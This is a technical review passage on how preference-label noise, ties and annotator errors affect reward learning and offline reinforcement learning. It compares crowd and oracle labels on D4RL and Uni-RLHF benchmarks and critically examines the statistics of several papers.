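*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise determine more about the reward than unlimited error-free comparisons. Error-free comparisons give only the order of the options, not the differences in reward between them. Noisy comparisons also determine those differences, because each Bradley-Terry probability corresponds to exactly one difference in total reward (*When Your AIs Deceive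 You*, 2024).

The lack of information about how much better one option is than another can matter even in a deterministic task. Knox and colleagues built small tasks to show this, and this example uses the same idea. A robot can finish by a shortcut, which takes one step and gives a reward of −1, or by a longer route of two steps. After finishing, it stands still and receives a reward of 0.

| Cost of each step on the longer route | Total cost of the longer route | Better choice |
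|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | longer route |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | shortcut |

If each segment is a single step, an errorless oracle in both cases prefers standing still to a step on the longer route, and a step on the longer route to a step on the shortcut. More labels of this kind would never show which route has the higher total reward.

With enough labels, Bradley-Terry annotators would reveal the size of the step penalty. They would prefer a step on the longer route to standing still 40% of the time if the penalty were 0.4, and 35% if it were 0.6. But telling 40% from 35% with 95% reliability takes more than 1,000 labels on that one comparison, and a typical dataset has 2,000 labels in total. Skalse and colleagues caution that their result relies on infinite data and this exact form of noise, and that labels with many other kinds of noise would not reveal the sizes of reward differences.

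Even labels with Bradley-Terry noise can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, and that constant can change the best policy when a task can end early. In Knox and colleagues' example, a robot that loses 1 point per step should hurry to its goal. If the learned reward is 2 points higher at every step, the robot gains 1 point per step and maximizes its learned reward by avoiding the goal.

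### What ties and hesitation add

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap is P − y, where P is the model's current probability for the first segment and y is the first number in the label. If the two segments are truly equal, a forced choice sets y to 0 or 1 at random, and the resulting errors in the gradient cancel out only over many labels. A tie sets y to 0.5, the average of those random choices, so one tie gives the average gradient of many forced labels without their variance. This is consistent with B-Pref, where a scripted teacher that declared ties did better than the perfect oracle on a hard walking task.

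A tie can also give information about the size of a reward difference. Suppose an annotator in the route example calls any difference below 0.5 a tie. If a step on the longer route is 0.4 worse than standing still, the annotator calls a tie, and if it is 0.6 worse, the annotator prefers standing still. It would otherwise take over 1,000 forced choices to tell these two cases apart, but here one label is enough. The example is favourable because the annotator's threshold lies between the two differences. The standard loss treats a tie as a difference of exactly zero, so it would underestimate the difference of 0.4.

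By contrast, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) discard ties in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that ties don't help to discriminate between segments. A tie doesn't show which segment is better, but discarding it removes evidence that the gap between them is small.

Hesitation is informative only if people make fewer errors as the reward gap between two segments grows. Random slips are equally likely at any gap, so they only add variance. Ties can also mislead when a worker answers "equal" out of boredom or because the important detail is too small to see, since the label then pulls the learned gap towards zero even though the true gap is large.

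Several labels on the same pair can be combined into a graded label. If seven out of ten favour the first segment, the matching reward gap between the two segments is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Xu and colleagues tried ten labels per pair on two datasets. Their method averages the +1 and −1 scores, so a segment preferred seven times out of ten gets 0.4 per step. The resulting policies were as good as or better than those from a reward model fitted to the proportions.

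### A test with 300,000 labels

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) tested how Bradley-Terry noise affects learning at a much larger scale. In place of human annotators, it used a "gold" reward model, a 70-billion-parameter language model that scores answers to prompts. The researchers generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, giving 300,000 comparisons. One set of labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold score. For the other set, the researchers drew each label at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of these labels differed from the noiseless ones.

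They then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. To test each model, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, selected the answer the model scored highest in groups of different sizes, and looked up that answer's gold score. They recorded each model's highest average gold score across all group sizes.

The best score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with and without label noise. This curve explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation across the noiseless runs and 94.7% to 96.3% across the noisy ones. For the smallest model with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Aouad and colleagues suspect that scores from noisy labels follow the predicted curve closely only once there are enough labels for the noise to average out.

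Because improvement grows this slowly, adding or losing some labels changes it little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. If noise cut the effective number of labels from 300,000 by a factor of 2.8, as random flips at ε = 0.2 would on close pairs, the curve predicts a loss of about a seventh of the improvement gained over that range.

Bradley-Terry sampling mostly changes labels on pairs with similar scores, where a wrong choice does little harm. The noise also had exactly the form that the loss function assumes. The 33.6% is therefore not comparable to a flip rate of 0.336, which would multiply the number of labels needed by about 9.

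The study leaves gaps for offline control. It used no human labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. They ran the noisy test on the reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but not on the one with 4 billion. The fit also describes only the shape of the curve, so noise could lower every score without making the fit worse.

### Errors that depend on what the clip shows

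Random flips leave the majority of labels on the right side. Errors tied to the content of a clip may not. Li and colleagues write the general case by replacing the constant ε with a flip probability N that depends on the pair:

$$q = N + (1-2N)\,p$$

If N exceeds one half for some kind of pair, q is on the wrong side of one half for those pairs, even if the overall error rate is low.

Suppose a fast-walking robot leans forward, and workers often mistake the lean for the start of a fall. One pair in ten compares a leaning robot with an upright one. On these pairs, a viewer who reads the clips correctly prefers the leaning robot with probability 0.8, but misreading reverses 70% of the labels. The observed probability is then 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, so the inferred reward gap is −0.49 instead of +1.39. With random flips at a rate of 0.2, the observed probability on the same pairs would be 0.68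 and the inferred gap 0.75.

| Labels on pairs of this kind | Chance of a wrong majority, random flips | Chance of a wrong majority, misread lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 62% |
| 11 | 10% | 80% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | over 99% |

Collecting more labels averages out the random errors but reinforces the systematic one. If the workers label all other pairs correctly, misreading reverses only 7% of the dataset's labels, compared with 20% for the random flips. Yet the misreading produces the reward model that scores leaning wrongly, so a dataset's overall error rate is a poor guide to the quality of the learned reward.

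The calculation is the same if workers see the lean correctly but dislike it. Under Uni-RLHF's written rules, most labels may contradict the task reward on pairs where gait and distance conflict. Collecting more labels would then bring the reward model closer to the workers' standard and further from the task reward. That is an error only if the policy is meant to follow the task reward.

Some content-dependent errors are less harmful. Li and colleagues also model annotators who confuse similar clips, with a flip probability that rises as the distance between the clips falls. Similar clips often have similar rewards, so ranking them in the wrong order does little harm. However, one of their formulas exaggerates the confusion by setting the flip probability to 1 for nearly identical clips, when a person who can't tell two clips apart would be right half the time.

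### When the reward model memorises wrong labels

The calculations for random flips assume that correct labels can outweigh wrong ones. In a dataset of 2,000 pairs with one label each, a flip rate of 0.2 produces about 400 wrong labels. Because no pair has a second label, only labels on similar pairs can offset these errors.

A reward network is flexible enough to fit all 400 labels. The one in Uni-RLHF has three layers of 256 units, with more than 130,000 weights between those layers alone. Exact states and actions rarely repeat in a continuous simulator, so by Xu and colleagues' result, the reward that best fits the training data gives +1 to every step of a segment labeled as preferred, even if the label is wrong.

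Training may end well before the network reaches that fit. The network uses the same weights for every step, so learning that faster robots tend to be preferred lowers the loss on many pairs at once, while fitting a wrong label requires an exception for one pair. Wrong labels therefore tend to have a higher loss than correct ones partway through training.

Under this loss function, each label shifts the reward gap in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice. If the model correctly puts the first segment ahead by 3, a correct label has a weight of 0.05 and a wrong one has a weight of 0.95, about 20 times as much. Liang and colleagues point out this risk in DPO, where a label that contradicts the model's current ranking gets a larger weight even though it may be wrong. As training continues, such labels account for a growing share of the gradient.

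Agreement with the training labels gives a rough check on whether a reward model has fitted wrong labels. If 20% of the oracle labels are flipped, a reward model that orders every pair correctly agrees with about 80% of the labels. A model that agrees with 95% must have fitted many of the flipped ones.

Discarding the labels with the highest loss helps mainly on pairs where one option is clearly better. Liang and colleagues calculate how close a model must be to its final predictions before a correct label is sure to have a lower loss than a flipped one. At a flip rate of 0.3, if the better option wins 60% of the time, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values. If it wins 95% of the time, the same formula gives a margin of 18 points.

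These arguments show that a network can memorise wrong labels, but not how much harm this does. Xu and colleagues' experiments give some reason to think the harm can be limited. Their method turns each label directly into rewards of +1 and −1, so every wrong label enters the rewards in full. They drew the labels with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so some labels contradicted the task reward. Over nine locomotion datasets, policies trained this way had normalised scores totalling 587, compared with 506 for those trained with an ordinary reward model and 765 for those trained on the true rewards. The direct labels beat the reward model on seven of the nine datasets.

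One possible explanation is that policy training averages the rewards of many similar steps, so correct labels outweigh wrong ones. The experiment was also easier than the usual setting because every step used to train these policies came from a labelled clip, so the learned reward never had to generalise to unlabelled behaviour. In a standard dataset of a million steps, most steps have no label, and a memorised mistake can also distort the rewards of unlabelled steps that resemble the mislabelled clip.

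## How offline training absorbs or amplifies reward errors

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy by counting how often it ranks pairs of segments correctly. A policy, however, must choose an action in each state it reaches. A reward model can misjudge thousands of recorded steps without harming the policy if the policy never goes near them. It can also rank every labelled pair correctly and still produce a bad policy, because of an error in a single state where the choice of action matters.

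Offline algorithms such as IQL, CQL and TD3+BC keep the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset whatever the reward is, so a dataset of good behaviour can produce a fair policy even when the learned reward is poor. But these algorithms also add up the learned reward over many future steps, so a small reward error at one step can cause a bad decision much earlier in the run.

### What advantage weighting does to an error

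IQL's last step, imitating the recorded actions with more weight on the better ones, shows both effects in a small calculation. The weight is e^(βA). Here A is the action's advantage, meaning its Q-value minus the estimated value of the state, and β is a temperature factor that the researcher sets. If a dataset records action 1 n₁ times in some state and action 2 n₂ times, a policy that fits the weights exactly picks action 1 with probability

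$$\pi(a_1) = \frac{n_1 e^{\beta A_1}}{n_1 e^{\beta A_1} + n_2 e^{\beta A_2}}$$

Suppose the two actions are equally frequent, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and β is 3. The weights are 4.48 and 0.22, so the policy picks the better action 95% of the time. If label noise halves both advantages, the policy picks the better action 82% of the time. If an error reverses their signs, it does so only 5% of the time.

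Random flips at a rate of 0.2 roughly halve small reward gaps. Halving the gap here causes a loss of 13 percentage points, while reversing it causes a loss of 90. Doubling β to 6 would undo the halving, but no positive β can undo the reversal. Random flips are therefore usually less harmful than errors that reverse the reward. The exception is when flips shrink reward gaps unevenly, which can reverse the order of two actions if one of them has an uncertain outcome.

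How often an action appears in the data matters as much as its advantage. In this table, β stays at 3 and the frequency of the better action varies.

| Advantages of the better and worse action | Better action in 10% of recordings | In 50% | In 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and −0.5 (correct) | 69% | 95% | 99% |
| +0.25 and −0.25 (halved) | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 0 and 0 (no information) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
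| −0.5 and +0.5 (reversed) | under 1% | 5% | 31% |

When the better action is common in the data, a policy trained on an uninformative reward still chooses it 90% of the time, and halving the advantages does little harm. When the better action is rare, halving the advantages makes the policy favour the worse one. Label noise that is harmless on recordings of a skilled policy can therefore damage a policy trained on recordings of an unskilled one.

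### Benchmarks where the reward hardly matters

Shin and colleagues tested the extent of this effect on real benchmarks by replacing every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and training policies as usual. Neither replacement contains any information about which step was better. The results below are raw returns, averaged over three training runs, for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which uses the same exponential weighting as IQL.

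| Dataset | True reward | Average reward at every step | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper-random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Maze2D-medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Flow-merge-random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

On Hopper-medium and HalfCheetah-medium, training with the true reward improved policies little or not at all. On Maze2D-medium, where a ball has to roll to a fixed target but the recorded trajectories lead to random places, policies trained without the true reward did worse than random actions. The same happened on Flow-merge, a traffic task with recordings of random behaviour.

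Shin and colleagues expressed the comparison as a percentage. They divided the gap between the true-reward policy and the best of the three uninformed alternatives (average, zero and random) by the gap between the true-reward policy and the worst of them. For Maze2D-medium, the result is (134.6 − 44.8)/(134.6 − 30.5), or 86%. With a threshold of 20%, they kept five of the 17 datasets for testing learned rewards: two Maze2D mazes, Flow-merge, HalfCheetah-random and a robot-kitchen task.

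With zero rewards, every advantage in AWR is zero and every weight is e⁰ = 1, so AWR becomes plain imitation, which explains the zero-reward results. A constant reward can do better because the total reward then depends on how long each recording lasted. A hopper's run ends when it falls, so with a positive constant at every step, the actions that kept it upright longest earn the most. This probably explains why the constant reward scored 130 on Hopper-random and the zero reward only 29. HalfCheetah runs never end early, and the two replacements performed about equally there.

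The test is weaker on expert recordings. With the true reward, AWR scored only 468 on HalfCheetah-expert, compared with 12,135 for the reference expert, so the trivial rewards matched a policy that had barely learned the task. The results for the medium datasets are more convincing, and they matter more here because comparisons of crowd and oracle labels rely on those datasets. On Hopper-medium, a policy trained on crowd labels can score within a few points of the task-reward baseline simply because imitating the data is enough to reach that score.

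On the retained tasks, the score depends on the quality of the learned reward. With 15 oracle comparisons on Maze2D-medium, Shin and colleagues reached 72% of the true-reward performance when they chose pairs at random and 86% when they chose the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. On HalfCheetah-medium, both methods scored slightly above 100%, so a researcher using only that dataset would have concluded that the choice of pairs didn't matter.

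### The survival instinct

Zero and constant rewards are uninformative, but they don't push the policy in the wrong direction. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) also tested rewards that could mislead the policy. They trained five algorithms across 15 locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks, using zero rewards, a random number between 0 and 1 for every step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several datasets, policies trained on these rewards beat both the recorded behaviour and plain imitation, and a few beat policies trained on the true reward.

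The explanation starts from a small grid world where a robot must reach a key and avoid lava. Each recording stopped if the robot touched lava, but a robot that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for steps with few recordings and assumes the worst about anything after a recording ends. It therefore rates short recordings poorly, whatever rewards they contain, and the longest recordings are the ones that reach the key. All three wrong rewards produced the same policy, which reached the key. Plain imitation failed because an action can appear often in the data and still lead to a place where the recordings stop.

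Li, Misra and colleagues call this pull towards well-recorded territory a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

Here r̃ is the wrong reward, and c is a penalty of 1 for any step that is not in the data. Training still maximises r̃, but only over policies that take steps found in the data. The wrong reward can do little damage if all of those policies are good, but it can cause training to select a bad one if there are any. The proof also requires that the data contain every step the best policy would take.

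Li, Misra and colleagues estimate how protective a dataset is by training a policy on each of three wrong rewards, then dividing the best achievable return by the worst policy's shortfall from it. If the best return is 100 and the worst policy earns 80, the estimate is 100/20 = 5. With ATAC, one of the two provably pessimistic algorithms in the study, Hopper-expert and Walker2d-expert have an infinite estimate because none of the wrong rewards lowered the return.

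Episode lengths show the effect on tasks where the robot can fall. The figures below give the average number of steps before a fall, out of a possible 1,000, over ten training runs. They measure only balance, and a robot that stays upright may still be slow.

| Dataset and algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium, ATAC | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
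| Hopper-medium, IQL | 571 | 446 | 539 | 595 | 631 |
| Hopper-medium, CQL | 851 | 504 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay, ATAC | 923 | 986 | 968 | 968 | 817 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay, IQL | 660 | 42 | 314 | 211 | 120 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay, CQL | 945 | 88 | 71 | 35 | 73 |

Recordings in Hopper-medium last 457 steps on average, and longer ones have higher returns, almost in proportion. This is partly because the task reward includes a point for every step the hopper stays upright. An algorithm that favours long recordings therefore favours high returns.

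The medium-replay datasets offer much less protection against wrong rewards. Their behaviour is mixed, so a policy can stay within the data and still perform poorly. ATAC's walker usually stayed upright, but policies trained with wrong rewards generally scored below those trained with the true reward. HalfCheetah runs all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality, and in most cases policies trained with wrong rewards did no better than imitation. On HalfCheetah-medium-expert, where recorded scores range from 0 to nearly 100, performance fell as the reward departed further from the true one.

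Li, Misra and colleagues conclude that IQL tolerates wrong rewards better than CQL, which nearly failed on Walker2d, but most of CQL's collapse there came from a change they made to the data. In the runs with wrong rewards, they deleted the recorded steps in which the robot fell. When they deleted those steps but kept the true reward, CQL's walker lasted 88 steps instead of 945 (third column of the table). They suspect that training becomes unstable without a signal that an episode has ended. Labels may therefore not be the cause when CQL collapses on some tasks in Uni-RLHF.

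A second caveat is that Li, Misra and colleagues used the true task to choose their settings. For each dataset and each wrong reward, they tried up to four settings and kept the one that scored best on that task. For IQL, they chose between β = 0.3 and β = 3. In the earlier example with equally frequent actions, β = 0.3 gives the better action a probability of 57% with correct advantages and 43% with reversed ones, so the policy is close to pure imitation. Someone with only a wrong reward would not know to choose that setting.

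On the robot-arm tasks, protection from reward errors depended on how the researchers ended the recordings. They stopped each successful attempt when it reached the goal and marked it as finished, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. With these recordings, IQL's success rate declined gradually as the reward got worse. In the original environment, successes and failures both last 500 steps, and according to Li, Misra and colleagues, such data generally offer no such protection.

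None of these experiments used preference labels. A reward learned from labels with one in five flipped still mostly agrees with the true reward, so it should do less damage than a reversed reward. If ATAC keeps a hopper upright for 1,000 steps when trained on the reversed reward, label errors are unlikely to make the hopper fall on that dataset. Li, Misra and colleagues recommend also training on wrong rewards as a control, and a comparison of label sources needs the same control. Otherwise, similar scores could mean that the labels were equally good or hardly mattered.

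The pull towards the data also weakens the effect of correct labels. If the recordings mostly show behaviour that the user doesn't want, relabelling them with a better reward may not correct the policy. For example, annotators who prefer a normal gait can have little influence on a policy trained mostly on recordings of hopping on one leg.

### How a reward error joins the wrong pieces

Pessimism in the standard algorithms guards against actions that the dataset doesn't contain, but not against a recorded action whose learned reward is too high, because the algorithm assumes the learned reward is correct.

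An error in the learned reward spreads backwards through the value estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, an excess reward of 1 at one step raises the estimated value 50 steps earlier by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, along any path that leads there. An excess of 0.01 at every step raises the estimated value by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. If the values of all available actions rise equally, the policy's choice stays the same, but an excess that follows only one action can change it. The maximum in the Q-value target makes this more likely because it favours actions whose values are overestimated.

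*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how reward errors can undermine one of offline learning's main strengths, joining parts of different recordings. In its example, an agent starts in state 1 or 2, passes through state 3 or 4, and finishes in state 5 or 6. The dataset contains four recorded paths, and a fifth, 1→4→5, can be assembled from the first half of one and the second half of another.

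| Path | Recorded? | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→3→5 | yes | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1→4→6 | yes | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2→4→5 | yes | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 2→4→6 | yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1→4→5 | no | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Most of the error on the assembled path comes from the step from state 4 to state 5, which has a true reward of 2 but a learned reward of 3. An algorithm based on Q-values works backwards, so the best continuation from state 4 appears to be worth 3. From state 1, going to state 4 then appears to be worth 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, while going to state 3 appears to be worth 2 + 2 = 4. The policy chooses state 4 and earns 3.0 instead of 4.0.

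All four comparison labels in the example are correct, and the learned returns rank all four pairs correctly, so this reward model would score 100% accuracy on the labelled pairs. But the labels on whole paths left too much freedom in how to divide each return between its steps. Wrong labels can only increase the danger, because they also distort the returns themselves.

Tu and colleagues' remedy, DTR, limits how freely the policy can join parts of different recordings. It builds on the decision transformer, a sequence model that learns to predict the recorded action from recent states and actions and the remaining return in that recording. To use the model, the user specifies a high return, and the model produces actions like those in high-return recordings. In the example, DTR would compare only the two recorded paths from state 1, with learned returns of 4.0 and 3.0, and go to state 3.

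A pure decision transformer gives up most of the benefit of joining recordings, so DTR adds a Q-value term to the training objective:

$$L_\pi = L_{\text{imitation}} - \lambda(\text{step}) \cdot Q$$

The weight λ rises from zero during training, so the policy first learns to reproduce good recordings and is only later trained to improve on them. Each reward model in DTR's ensemble gives very similar scores to different steps, so Tu and colleagues rescale each model's scores before averaging them to label the data. Rescaling after averaging also widened the differences between steps but exaggerated the errors.

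They tested DTR on Uni-RLHF's crowd labels, with five training runs per dataset. The scores are normalised averages.

| Method | Nine locomotion datasets | Six robot-hand datasets |
|---|---|---|
| IQL on the learned reward | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| Decision transformer | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| Transformer with a Q-value term (QT) | 78.3 | 41.1 |
| DTR | 82.9 | 49.1 |

The best earlier method in the locomotion comparison, a diffusion model called FTB, averaged 77.4. Holding the weight λ constant lowered DTR's locomotion score to 79.6, and omitting the rescaling lowered it to 80.3.

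DTR's improvement over IQL is uneven. Its score on Hopper-medium rose from 50.8 to 90.7, which accounts for 46% of the total locomotion gain, while the three HalfCheetah datasets together gained less than four points. ATAC also performed well on Hopper-medium with wrong rewards, so some of DTR's advantage there may come from staying close to long recordings rather than from correcting reward errors. Training DTR on zero rewards would help separate the two effects. The IQL locomotion scores also come from Uni-RLHF's published results, not from new runs under identical conditions.

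A test with the true task reward gives better evidence that DTR addresses a fault in learned rewards. Rescaling improved performance with rewards learned from crowd labels but significantly lowered it with the true reward. This fits the idea that rescaling compensates for learned rewards that are too similar from step to step, and does harm when the differences are already right. The experiments measure final scores, so they don't establish how often IQL joins the wrong pieces of trajectories.

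### What the theory guarantees

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan, Uehara and colleagues prove how good a policy can be when the only information about the reward comes from comparisons. Their method keeps every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then looks for the policy that performs best, relative to a reference such as the recorded behaviour, under the least favourable of those functions. In the example from Tu and colleagues, the method would keep reward functions in which the step from 4 to 5 is worth only 2, which would count against the assembled path.

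If the environment's dynamics are known, then with high probability the policy falls short of a chosen target policy by at most

$$\text{constant} \times C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{N}}$$

where N is the number of labelled pairs, M measures the variety of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Halving the bound takes about four times as many labels. The proof assumes that

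- annotators' choices follow a known rule such as the Bradley-Terry model
- the true reward is among the functions considered
- returns are bounded
- the data cover the target policy.

The factor κ grows quickly with the range of possible returns, because nearly unanimous answers give little information about how much two returns differ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, κ is about 5 if the returns of two trajectories can differ by at most 1, and about 150 if they can differ by up to 5. The number of labels that suffices grows as κ², so it is nearly 900 times larger in the second case.

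C measures how well the data cover the target policy. In ordinary offline learning, where the data include a reward for every step, each of the target's steps only needs to appear somewhere in the data. When the labels compare whole trajectories, the target's complete trajectories may need to be reasonably common. For example, if the target's action appears half the time at each of ten steps, independently, each step is half as common in the data as under the target policy, but the full sequence is 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024 as common.

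A two-step task illustrates why step coverage can fail. Suppose half the recordings go left then right, the other half go right then left, and annotators judge them equal. Going left twice could be the best plan or the worst, and no number of these labels can show which, although recorded rewards for each step would. Zhan and colleagues prove more generally that, with step coverage alone, the loss on some tasks stays large no matter how many labels are collected. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) obtains a guarantee from step coverage of a single target policy, but its bound also depends on constants for how well preferences identify the reward over a bounded range of returns. The two results are compatible because Zhan and colleagues show that step coverage is insufficient only when no further assumptions are made.

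The theory also includes a case in which offline training can absorb reward errors. When the reference is the recorded behaviour, Zhan and colleagues' method returns a policy at least as good as that behaviour, with high probability and under the same assumptions. But finding the policy with the best worst-case performance is computationally hard in general. The usual procedure fits one reward model and passes it to IQL or CQL without doing that search, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

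Zhan and colleagues assume that annotators' inconsistencies follow the choice model. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) instead considers an adversary who inspects the dataset and changes up to a share ε of the pairs in any way, by reversing labels or altering the recorded trajectories. Random label flips are a mild case of this corruption.

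The method fits the reward to the fraction 1 − ε of pairs it can explain best and ignores the rest, then chooses a policy cautiously, with protection against corrupted recordings. The guarantees assume that rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, that ε is known, and that the dataset is large enough to make ordinary sampling error negligible. How the possible loss grows with ε depends on the dataset's coverage.

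| What the data must cover | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Every direction in which the features can vary | almost ε |
| The directions that the target policy needs | ε^(1/4) |
| Those directions, plus a stricter condition on the target's average features | √ε |

Cutting the corruption rate ε from 16% to 1% divides √ε by four but ε^(1/4) by only two. The √ε result also requires more varied data as corruption increases, because its theorem requires the coverage constant to be at least 5ε.

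As labels accumulate, the sampling error in these bounds shrinks to zero, but the part that depends on ε remains. If labels are instead flipped at random at a known rate, a corrected loss can approach the right answer given enough data. When the goal is the task reward, labels from crowd workers who consistently rank gait above speed resemble the corruption Mandal and colleagues study.

The bounds are of little use as predictions for a particular robot. They contain factors such as H², where H is the number of steps in a run, while the actual loss can grow only in proportion to H. For runs of hundreds of steps, they describe how the loss scales with corruption but not how large it will be. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations, in a large grid world.

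Mandal and colleagues find that broad coverage limits the damage from corrupted pairs, because varied comparisons make the reward easier to recover. But broad coverage also removes protection against a wrong reward in the results of Li, Misra and colleagues, because varied recordings leave more bad policies that training could select. Which effect dominates depends on whether the labels are good enough to identify the reward. A few hundred unreliable labels may do less harm on a narrow set of competent recordings, while training with thousands of mostly correct labels can make use of a diverse set.

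## Crowd and oracle labels compared on the same offline tasks

Yuan and colleagues compared crowd and oracle labels on 24 D4RL datasets (nine locomotion, six AntMaze and nine Adroit), changing only the labels. They trained one set of reward models on crowd labels and another on oracle labels, used each set to assign rewards to the recorded steps, and trained policies with IQL, CQL and TD3+BC. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and evaluated the policies by the task reward.

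They also tried two kinds of reward network. The first is the small network described earlier, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which scores each step on its own. The second is a transformer, which scores a step in the light of the steps before it. It also gives each step in the segment a weight, so that one decisive moment can count for more than the rest:

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{e^{\sum_t w_t^0 \hat r_t^0}}{e^{\sum_t w_t^0 \hat r_t^0} + e^{\sum_t w_t^1 \hat r_t^1}}$$

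Here r̂ₜ is the score of step t given everything up to that step, and the weights wₜ add up to 1 over the segment. The two networks also had different learning rates, and the MLP was an ensemble of three while the transformer was a single network.

### The group averages

These are the average normalised scores that Yuan and colleagues report.

| Tasks | Algorithm | Task-reward baseline | Oracle, MLP | Crowd, MLP | Oracle, transformer | Crowd, transformer |
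|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | IQL | 81.63 | 73.7 | 73.29 | 69.9 | 69.09 |
| Locomotion | CQL | 78.28 | 50.9 | 50.14 | 52.09 | 55.65 |
| Locomotion | TD3+BC | 76.45 | 74.8 | 51.86 | 63.33 | 71.76 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 57.17 | 58.91 | 55.94 | 57.67 | 56.12 |
| AntMaze | CQL | 50.71 | 29.3 | 37.06 | 45.55 | 50.14 |
| AntMaze | TD3+BC | 19.33 | 28.38 | 23.75 | 21.62 | 25.43 |
| Adroit | IQL | 59.43 | 53.46 | 49.33 | 55.39 | 54.08 |
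| Adroit | CQL | 2.1 | 42.39 | 40.2 | 41.57 | 42.22 |
| Adroit | TD3+BC | 14.22 | 2.64 | 1.83 | 5.4 | 5.62 |

Crowd labels beat oracle labels in one of the nine rows with the MLP and in six with the transformer. Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowd labels are competitive with oracle labels in most environments and sometimes significantly improve results with CQL and TD3+BC.

Crowd labels can fairly be called competitive with oracle labels in the IQL results. They trail in all six comparisons, but never by more than 4.1 points. The claim that crowd labels improve performance is less well supported. Using crowd labels instead of oracle labels raised TD3+BC's score on the locomotion tasks by 8 points with the transformer, but lowered it by 23 points with the MLP.

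On Walker2d-medium, the crowd labels contained enough information to train a good policy, but TD3+BC with the MLP did not learn one from them. It scored 86.0 from oracle labels and 26.3 from crowd labels. With the transformer, the same crowd labels gave 84.1, slightly more than the 80.3 from oracle labels, so the low MLP score does not show that the workers did a bad job.

CQL's worst failures depend little on who gave the labels. On Hopper-medium-replay with the MLP, it scored 2.1 with oracle labels and 1.8 with crowd labels, but 95.1 with the task reward.

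Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer suits crowd labels because people also judge a clip by its key events. The averages give this some support, since switching from the MLP to the transformer raised the crowd-label score in eight of nine rows but the oracle-label score in only four.

### How much three runs can show

Yuan and colleagues report the standard deviation between the three runs for every dataset, which allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty in each average. If the runs are independent and a dataset's standard deviation is s, the average over nine datasets has a standard error of

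$$\frac{1}{9}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\frac{s_i^2}{3}}$$

For IQL on the locomotion tasks with the MLP, the gap between label sources is 0.4 points with a standard error of 1.5, so it could easily have gone the other way. Five of the 18 gaps are about twice their standard error or more:

| Comparison | Better labels | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, locomotion, MLP | oracle | 22.9 | 5.4 |
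| TD3+BC, AntMaze, MLP | oracle | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| TD3+BC, locomotion, transformer | crowd | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| CQL, AntMaze, MLP | crowd | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| CQL, AntMaze, transformer | crowd | 4.6 | 2.3 |

None of them involves IQL, and the better source varies among them. Three runs also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, so the last two gaps could well be due to chance.

A single bad run can change the result of a comparison. For IQL on the Adroit task hammer-expert, the crowd-label score with the MLP is 91.2, with a standard deviation of 62.3. Two runs near 127 and one near 19 would produce those figures. If the third run had also scored near 127, the Adroit gap between oracle and crowd labels would have been about 0.1 points instead of 4.1.

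The standard errors also reflect only how much training varies across the three runs, not how much the results would change with different crowd workers, because each dataset has one set of crowd labels. The 18 comparisons reuse those label sets, so counting them as 18 separate trials would overstate the evidence.

### Mistakes in the tables

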